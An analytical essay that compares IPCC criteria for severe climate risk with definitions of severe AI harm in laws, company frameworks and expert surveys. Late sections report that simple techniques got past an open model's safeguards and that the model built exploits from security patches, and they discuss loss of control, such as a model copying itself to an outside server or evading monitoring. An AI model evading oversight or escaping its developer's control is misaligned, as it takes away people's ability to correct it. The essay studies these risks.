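The council should build the shelters, since they cost less than $5 million, but the owner should leave the huts where they are. Both can use the same probability, and the scientists don't have to decide whether 10 per cent is high enough to "accept" that a surge is coming.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability *is* 10 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a further claim about it. A skater may be willing to bet at four to one that the ice will hold without accepting a theory about those odds. That seems right for one person's private belief, but it is less convincing for an IPCC team, whose members have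 to agree on a published confidence level and could have looked for more evidence first.

Betz's defence is that scientists can weaken a finding until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, which does not require them to give a probability. They might give a range of outcomes, say that an outcome is possible, or report how the result changes under different assumptions. His main example is the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. These range from knowing so little about a process that authors should just say so, to knowing enough to give a full probability distribution.

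Douglas objects that even a statement about uncertainty may be wrong, and that treating such an error as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the statement until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. Those claims could in principle be wrong, but decision-makers need not worry about that.

The reply succeeds, but weaker statements can be less useful. For the coastal town, scientists might begin with "a surge will kill 50 people by 2080". They could weaken this to "if the town builds no shelters, a large surge could kill between 10 and 200 people", and then to "we cannot rule out deaths from a surge". The last statement is very unlikely to be wrong, but the council already knew it. Betz notes the worry that policymakers might ignore cautious advice or make worse decisions because of it. He finds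 no detailed evidence that this happens, but thinks the question deserves study.

The IPCC publishes short labels as well as carefully worded ranges. Suppose a team's estimates of a probability run from 60 to 72 per cent, and it wants to use the word "likely", which means at least 66 per cent. The team could overstate the danger by using the word, or understate it by leaving the word out. Betz would advise the team to publish the range, but a summary figure with three levels of warming and a few confidence dots has no room for every range, so someone has to choose the nearest category.

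Practical constraints of this kind are one reason some philosophers think advisers cannot remain neutral. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion and argues that, for pragmatic reasons, science advisers must make value judgements. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues instead that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the results. It argues that climate science does not meet these conditions.

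In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) considers the argument from the consequences of error a powerful criticism of value-free science but not a complete refutation. According to Stamenkovic (2024), philosophers of science have clearly moved towards giving values a larger role at every stage of research. Stamenkovic asks them to examine the consequences of their models thoroughly. This is sensible, because a scientist who is allowed to use values to do good could also use them to favour a cause.

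Betz's defence works better for projections of key risks than for ratings of their severity. A team can report a range of heat deaths without deciding how bad a mistake would be. It cannot hedge the word "severe" in the same way, because more evidence about deaths would not reduce the disagreement about how many count as severe. Betz does not claim that the IPCC's reports always follow the guidance well.

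### Different views of danger

It matters who makes these judgements largely because people are likely to disagree about what is dangerous. According to AR4, people's perception of risk depends on their culture and social situation. Some may care most about an ecosystem because it shelters a popular endangered animal, and others about one that supports their livelihood.

Experts and the people affected may also define danger differently. AR4 notes that many studies linked dangerous interference mainly to large physical changes in the climate system. An expert far from the ice might define danger as the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses, while a hunter in the Arctic may judge it by whether the ice is still safe to cross. The two definitions can give different dates for when warming becomes dangerous, since the hunter may lose a way of life long before the ice sheet passes its threshold.

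The lists of key risks in AR6 vary by region. Chapter teams named the loss of cultural heritage as a key risk for small islands, mountain regions, Africa, Australasia and North America. They did not name it for Europe or Asia, although both have many historic towns on coasts and rivers. The Europe and Asia teams may have thought other risks more serious, included heritage under another heading, or found too little research. The lists alone cannot show how much of the variation comes from values and how much from local conditions and evidence.

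The AR5 review provides more direct evidence of disagreement, at least among governments and specialists. The United States found the chapter "heavy on the doom/gloom aspects" and wanted more about opportunities and ways to reduce vulnerability. Betts also wanted it to cover benefits. The authors replied to him that emphasizing harm was appropriate because Article 2 is about danger. These reviewers were commenting on the same text and much the same evidence, but disagreed about what a fair account should include.

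India was concerned about whose circumstances the chapter described. It counted 680 references, of which only 15 (about 2 per cent) were about developing countries and 98 were by the chapter's own authors. In a quick search, India found about 6,100 articles on the chapter's subject published since AR4, about half of them on developing countries. The authors said they had tried to find articles relevant to the chapter's specific perspective. We cannot tell from a quick search how many of the other articles were relevant, but the gap between 2 per cent and about half is large. If authors rely on research from rich countries, they may also adopt its assumptions about which losses to measure.

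We can learn little from these comments about what the public thinks, because the reviewers were officials and experts who chose to read a technical draft. Some groups' concerns may also be hard to find in the research literature. The IPCC considers losses of Indigenous knowledge and traditions already severe in some regions, but with limited evidence and medium agreement. It notes that these losses are difficult to measure.

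People's perceptions of a risk can change its size. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that people's ideas about risks and possible responses affect their capacity to adapt. If residents of the coastal town think that surges are harmless, fewer will leave when the warning comes and more will die. An assessor therefore has to study residents' beliefs to estimate the deaths, even if the assessor plans to ignore their opinion of how bad those deaths would be.

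### Who should make the judgements

Governments have the strongest claim to decide what counts as dangerous, since they signed the treaty and have to act on it. Betz gives the democratic argument that legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should choose a society's goals.

In practice, small groups of experts choose the definitions of severity, because governments do not negotiate the wording of the chapters. This protects the definitions from bargaining, since a country with high emissions cannot demand a higher threshold in exchange for its approval. But it also leaves the experts to make choices that the IPCC says depend partly on values.

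It can also be unclear who is responsible for a judgement. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014) argues that "no one owns the judgements" in IPCC reports. It therefore recommends that anyone managing a risk consult a climate scientist who has read the reports and understands how the IPCC works, instead of treating the reports as the expert. AR6 partly addresses this by naming the members of each assessment team, but readers still cannot tell which member wanted a lower threshold or what compromises the team made to reach agreement.

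For a local harm, the people affected often know best what they would lose. The coastal team accepted this when it declined to set a single global threshold. But neighbours may disagree, poor or marginalised residents may have little say in what their community decides, and people not yet born cannot take part. A global assessment also has to compare places, which it could not do if every community used its own measure.

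Scientists could also work out the results under several definitions and let others choose between them. In the earlier example of the city, the farming district and the island, they would publish all three columns of the table. A government that cares most about total deaths would look at the first, and one that wants to protect small communities would look at the third. Each could also check the other columns to see what its chosen definition leaves out.

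People on opposite sides of the philosophical dispute could support this. Rudner wanted scientists to state which value judgements they had made and which others they might have made. Betz, who thinks value-free advice is possible, recommends putting such assumptions after an "if", and notes that Douglas favours the same strategy. The two sides disagree about whether the result is free of values, but a team could follow the advice without settling that.

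The number of versions could become unmanageable. Three metrics, three scales and three cut-offs give 27 definitions for one risk, or 216 for eight risks. Authors would have to select a few, and their choice would again reflect what they thought worth showing. Before starting the assessment, they could ask governments and affected communities which definitions to include, because nobody would yet know which definition will produce the most convenient answer.

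*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* argues that people should use a scientific claim to justify public decisions only if it rests on shared standards of evaluation, and that scientists should hedge claims that depend on standards few people share. On this approach, a team could say without qualification that the deaths of thousands of children would be severe, but it would need an explicit "if" before saying the same about a decline in ski tourism.

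Survival might be another widely shared standard. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that vulnerability deserves particular attention when the survival of a society or ecosystem is at stake. Germany thought this too obvious to mention, but the authors kept it because people disagree so much about the importance of other things. But people could also disagree about what survival means. If all 2,000 islanders moved to a distant city and lived long lives there, a demographer might say that the community had survived, and the islanders might disagree.

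## How laws, companies and researchers define severe AI harm

AR6's health team set a number of deaths as its threshold for severe harm, while the coastal team described the losses that mattered without setting a threshold. Definitions of severe AI harm differ in much the same way: the European Union mostly relies on descriptions and California on numbers, and some researchers have combined both in one scale. The definitions also have different purposes, and a law may use one only to decide which companies have to assess and report their risks.

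### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This is close to the formula in AR5, although the Act does not require multiplying the two. The Act uses a narrower term, "systemic risk", for risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

Emergo by UL, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, quotes the EU AI Act's full definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. *Recital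 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

The definition contains no number, so much depends on the word "significant", as it does in the UN climate convention's description of adverse effects. It also excludes some very large harms because they are not specific to the most advanced models. For example, it would not cover lenders using simple software to refuse loans unfairly to millions of people. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI cover credit scoring, but the EU has postponed some of those rules until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

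A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, restates the legal definition as three essential characteristics and adds six "contributing" ones.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Nearest AR6 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable | None |
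| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as more people use the model | Magnitude |
| High velocity | The harm may arrive faster than anyone can mitigate it | Timing, ability to respond |
| Compounding or cascading | The harm can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Magnitude |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time, or is impossible | Magnitude, ability to respond |
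| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | None |

"Asymmetric impact" refers to how few people or events it takes to cause the harm, not to whether the harm falls mainly on the poor. The six characteristics do not include unequal burdens, which AR4 counted as a criterion, though the code lists discrimination among the risks that companies should consider.

The code's entry on reversibility is clearer than the IPCC's usage because it covers both permanent changes and changes that people could undo only with great effort or expense. Like AR6, the code doesn't specify how many characteristics a risk must have or how to weigh them.

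Companies must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, using a longer list that covers areas such as public mental health, the concentration of power and the welfare of non-human beings.

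### Who decides what is acceptable

For each of these risks, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", as a probability distribution, or as a range of percentages and euros. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself and allowing a safety margin for error. For the four risks that every company must assess, the criteria must include tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

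In the IPCC's terms, a capability tier measures something closer to hazard than to risk. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is more dangerous if hospitals are slow to fix those flaws, and less dangerous if the hospitals have good backups. The European Commission lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the affected environment as sources of risk, which prompts assessors to consider exposure and vulnerability. But a company could define its tiers without considering either. Reisinger and colleagues warned against a similar practice, inferring flood risk from the frequency of floods alone.

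An AI company also has a financial interest in the answer, which an IPCC author team normally doesn't. The company must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that companies still have considerable discretion. They use different methods, baselines and report formats, which makes it hard to compare their evaluations of biological risk.

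### Deaths and dollars in American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

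New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The two legislatures started with different numbers for much the same kind of disaster, and no scientific finding could show whether 50 or 100 was correct. But elected representatives voted for these numbers, while the IPCC's author teams had no such mandate when they chose theirs.

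### Companies' own definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a far higher threshold than California's. To be worth tracking, a risk also had to be plausible, measurable and "net new", meaning that it went beyond what people could already do without the model. The harm also had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

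That last requirement overlaps with AR6's timing and ability to respond. Together, the criteria are easier for sudden disasters to meet than for gradual harms. A slow loss of trust in elections, for instance, would be hard to measure and not immediate, so it would probably qualify only if someone found a way to measure it and showed that nobody could repair it. The 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had included.

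Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concerns harms large enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. It gives existential risk as a clear example but sets no threshold, arguing that society should decide which lesser harms are severe, based on its tolerance for risk and its idea of harm. AR6 gave a similar reason for not judging importance. Engineers still have to choose which dangers to work on before society decides, and the paper concentrates on deliberate misuse and on AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

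### Proposals for "intolerable" risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed how to do so. Its definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

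Calling a change "unwelcome" is an explicit value judgement, because one group may welcome a change in social norms that dismays another. Raman and colleagues recommend that companies, governments and other groups deliberate together about thresholds. They offer thresholds for some outcomes but do not "explicitly draw red lines". Where evidence is limited, they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

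Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops and other feedback, they added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, because AI's cumulative effect on important areas of life might be the most insidious harm. They argue that thresholds based only on capabilities leave out large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. They also consider capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but acknowledge that estimates of rare catastrophes can also be too uncertain to set a clear threshold.

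### A scale with six levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more exact scale. It adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability and harm of each. For AI, an assessor rates each scenario's severity on one scale and its likelihood on another. Each step on the likelihood scale is a factor of ten.

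| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | People unemployed for a year or more, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant as $400 billion) | 12 million | The Iraq War |
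| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (probably a misprint) | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | A third world war |

The death thresholds above level 1 come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The first threshold is 21, and the next ones are

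21 × 34 = 714

714 × 55 = 39,270

39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030

3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

which Wisakanto and colleagues round. They wanted the levels to spread out quickly because AI harms can cascade through society, and they chose the starting point to give practical sizes. The formula makes the scale regular, but it is not evidence that 700 deaths is where "severe" should begin. The levels are also wide. A disaster that kills 50,000 people and one that kills 3 million are both "devastating".

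They then converted deaths into other kinds of harm. At the first three levels, each death corresponds to $10 million of damage and about 300 people out of work for a year or more. The same rates would give $400 billion at level 4 and about a billion unemployed at level 5, so the printed figures for those entries look wrong. AR6 did not specify how many people in chronic water scarcity would be as bad as one death from heat. This scale makes such comparisons, so a reader who thinks 300 lost jobs are much less bad than a death can see where to disagree.

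The scale also has rows for geopolitics, social disruption and the environment. It lists Brexit alongside the Iraq War as an example of a "devastating" event. Many British voters wanted Brexit, and few people on either side would have thought it comparable to 40,000 deaths, so the example probably reflects its authors' views more than the severity of the event.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that probability estimates are partly subjective, but don't present the conversion rates as value judgements. They require assessors to write down their evidence, assumptions and uncertainties.

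### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts from 37 countries how severe 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the five years to late 2030. The 24 kinds came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications to take part.

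The study used the Delphi method, as AR6 had for its reasons for concern. In September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk they knew about. An expert who gave "catastrophic" 20 points, for example, was estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. In October and November, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

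The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These scenarios are similar to AR6's low and high adaptation. However, AR6 defined "high" as close to the maximum possible, while Saeri and colleagues gave only a short description, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

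The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Environment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor, reversible damage at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Damage that is at least partly reversible | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
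| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Collapse of ecosystems or extinction of species | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent or worse | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

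The scale includes democracy, so it covers harms that kill nobody, but ranking those harms requires judgment. Interference in a national election is rated "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000, and many voters would object to that rating.

The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after learning in a trial with six experts that some AI risks may already cause more damage than that each year. The higher threshold fits the usual idea of a catastrophe better, but the change also shows how a harm can stop counting as catastrophic because it has become common.

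### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
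|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The average severities are almost the same, but the chances of catastrophe differ. Averaging treats the five levels as equal steps, as Mach and colleagues did with AR5's ratings, but the financial threshold for "severe" on this scale is 100 times that for "substantial", and the threshold for "catastrophic" is 1,000 times that for "severe". Kaplan and Garrick's objection to reducing a risk to one number applies here too, and the last two columns are more informative than the first.

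These chances cannot simply be added together, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. If the catastrophes would either all happen or not happen at all, it would be 10 per cent. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

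The estimates may be too high. People worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35 per cent, but one tournament required 800 million deaths for an event to count, so the figures are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means a 20 per cent estimate in their survey could be 2 per cent on a platform.

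### Where the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the group's average. Individual experts differed much more, especially about how likely a catastrophe was. Every expert also named the three risks that worried them most, and no risk was named by more than 26.8 per cent of them. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth in the severity ratings. Experts may worry about harms that the scale doesn't capture well, or may judge risks differently outside their own field.

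The experts disagreed partly about facts. Some thought the danger from AI that pursues its own goals was implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic".

The Delphi experts also disagreed about what to compare a harm with. One expert described a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. An assessor could compare the formula with a perfect test, or with an expensive blood test that many of those patients would never get. AR6's teams partly avoided this problem because their instructions were to count only the harm that climate change adds. The Delphi experts had no equally clear instruction, so two of them could agree about the deaths and still rate the harm differently.

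The panel agreed more about who would suffer. It judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues think people disagree about vulnerability largely because of facts and about responsibility largely because of values. Their definition of vulnerability includes exposure, which the IPCC treats separately.

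### How many dollars to a death

The definitions differ most in how they relate deaths to money. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of people gives a rough comparison.

| Definition | People | Financial loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
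| New York's 2025 bill | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, "severe" | 700 killed | $7 billion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "severe" | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Only the six-level scale deliberately equates a number of deaths with a financial loss. Under the other definitions, a harm qualifies by reaching either threshold, and nobody claims the two are equally bad. But the ratio between them shows which threshold is easier to reach. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss about twice that of the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

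This affects how to read the study's main result, because an expert who gave a risk a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe might have expected mass death or only a year of very costly fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of 1 million.

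Even the threshold of a million deaths is lower than AR6's for health. A million deaths spread evenly over five years is 200,000 a year, or 0.25 per 10,000 people worldwide. AR6's health team required at least 2 per 10,000, eight times as many, before calling an impact merely "severe".

### How international assessments choose their risks

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment. Its 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It selects risks by where they come from and has no threshold for how bad a harm must be, nor a list of severity criteria like AR6's. A harm from older technology could therefore fall outside its scope however many people it affected.

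The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members are to publish yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Like the IPCC's reports, these must inform policy without prescribing it. The founding resolution contains no criteria for ranking risks. It also limits the panel to non-military matters, a political decision that excludes autonomous weapons however severe their harms.

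### Which of AR6's criteria they use

The table compares the definitions with AR6's four criteria.

| Document | Magnitude | Likelihood | Timing | Ability to respond | Admits a value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, in words | Yes | Yes, as speed and persistence | Partly, through speed and the effort of repair | No, but companies must justify what they accept |
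| California's SB 53 | Yes, in numbers | Yes, as "foreseeable and material" | No | No | No |
| New York's 2025 bill | Yes, in numbers | Yes, as "unreasonable risk" | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, in numbers | Yes, as "plausible" | Yes, if immediate | Yes, if impossible to remedy | Not in its criteria |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, in words | Not in its definition | Not in its definition | Not in its definition | Yes, leaves severity to society |
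| Raman and colleagues | Yes, in words | Yes | Not in their definition | Partly, through mitigation | Yes, recommend wide deliberation |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Yes, in six levels | Yes, in bands | Only as the period assessed | Only as assumptions about safeguards | Only that estimates are subjective |
| Saeri and colleagues | Yes, in five levels | Yes, as percentages | Only as a five-year limit | Through two scenarios | Yes, call comparisons between harms "difficult judgments" |

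Every document uses magnitude, and almost all use likelihood. Timing and ability to respond are much less common, though both affect how bad a harm is. The two state laws omit both, so a billion-dollar loss that insurers repay within a month counts the same as one that a town needs a generation to recover from.

### Whether to use a single number

The case for a single threshold is strongest in law, because a company can find out in advance what the law covers and a court can count the dead or add up the damage. A common number would also remove some of the discretion that GovAI describes, since every company would have to estimate the chance of the same outcome. It would stop a developer from choosing a definition of severe harm that its own product avoids.

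However, a court can count deaths only after they happen, and these laws are meant to prevent them. Before a model is released, one expert might put the chance of a disaster that kills more than 50 people at 1 in 100, and another at 1 in 100,000. The threshold defines the event they are forecasting, but it doesn't determine which forecast is right or how large a chance is "material".

A numerical threshold can also miss a large harm that is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 2 million applicants over several years, and each loses $5,000 in wages. The total is $10 billion, ten times California's threshold. But the law's definition would not cover this harm, even with a lower threshold, because nobody dies, no property is damaged, and there is no single incident. Political and cultural losses are even harder to measure, because a count of deaths or dollars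 cannot show that an election was unfair or that a community has stopped using its language.

Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to update it.

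A law could instead make a numerical threshold sufficient but not necessary for a harm to count as severe. More than 50 deaths would always qualify, and a named panel could add other harms if it published its reasons. Companies would still have a clear rule for harms above the threshold, but less certainty about other harms. The panel would also need its own criteria.

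## Applying the IPCC's criteria to AI harms

Anyone who judges AI harms case by case could use AR6's four criteria of magnitude, likelihood, timing and ability to respond. Three very different harms make a reasonable test of them: an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid, a lasting loss of entry-level jobs, and the loss of human control over an advanced AI system.

The parts of a climate risk have rough counterparts in AI risk. A model's capabilities correspond to the hazard. Exposure and vulnerability depend on who has the model and what they could use it to damage. Safeguards, such as filters on the model or spare parts at a power station, correspond to adaptation.

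### An attack on a power grid

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. An attack that destroyed large transformers would do far more harm, because replacing them can take more than a year.

Suppose an attack leaves 2 million people without power for a week in winter, and 60 of them die. The deaths pass California's threshold of 50, but they come to only 0.3 per 10,000 people, well below the 2 per 10,000 that AR6's health team required. Investigators cannot settle whether to use the total or the rate by gathering more facts about the attack.

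Most of the recent evidence on likelihood concerns what models can do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software flaws from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

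These results don't give the chance of a blackout. An attacker who breaks into a utility's office computers must want to cause one, and still has to reach the equipment that controls the grid, understand it and defeat its safety devices. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent over five years, but that figure also covers biological and autonomous weapons. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts considered information, finance and national security, rather than energy, the most vulnerable sectors across most risks.

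The timing is clearer because the relevant abilities already exist. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the agencies that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users. Anthropic also expected the abilities to spread, but thought it was worth delaying that. During the delay, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

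Utilities can respond by isolating their control systems, repairing flaws, practising manual operation and storing spare transformers. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Grid equipment usually gets updates much more slowly than a browser.

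### A lasting loss of entry-level jobs

In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The same year, the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market and found no discernible disruption.

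Both findings could be right. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers, and a tenth of them lose their jobs, total employment falls by only 0.2 per cent. So an assessor could rate the harm as serious for one group or negligible for the country, much as AR6's health team got different results for African infants and for the whole world. Both studies are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

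The usual measures may miss part of the loss. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed, but may earn less for years. If 2 million people each earned $10,000 a year less for five years, the total would be

2 million × $10,000 × 5 = $100 billion,

which is enough to count as "catastrophic" on the Delphi study's scale, although nobody has died and every one of them may have a job. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey, describe a further harm that leaves no trace in income at all: people could be safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose, because machines do everything better.

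On likelihood, the Delphi experts gave each of five risks, including "inequality and unemployment", more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective protections in place. But they rated unemployment together with inequality, and over five years, so the figure isn't a forecast about first jobs.

On timing, the harm builds up slowly, which gives governments time to act but also makes it easy to overlook. It may also persist. Studies have found that people who graduated during recessions earned less for as long as ten years. Recessions are temporary, but if firms permanently stop training beginners, later graduates will have the same trouble, and the firms may eventually run short of experienced staff.

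Governments have more ways to respond than a utility under attack does. They can subsidise first jobs, pay for retraining, or tax the gains from automation and share them. Economists can test whether a subsidy creates jobs, but whether a government will pay for one depends on voters, so a team that rates the ability to respond as low because it expects no subsidy is making a political forecast.

### Losing control of an advanced system

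"Loss of control" covers events of very different scale. A model might copy itself to an outside server, and its developer might delete the copy the next day. At the other extreme, AI systems might permanently take over decisions that people now make. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes, which affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential disasters, after which humanity could never recover its full potential.

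Defining the harm as *permanent* loss of control settles several of the ratings before anyone has looked at the evidence. A permanent loss is irreversible by definition, so it scores highly on magnitude and on inability to respond. It would be better to start with a smaller event, such as a model that evades its developer's monitoring for a month, and then ask how likely that is to become permanent.

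The likelihood is hard to estimate because no such catastrophe has happened. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. But Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for such rare events are very uncertain, and the Delphi experts disagreed about whether AI that pursues its own goals is a plausible danger.

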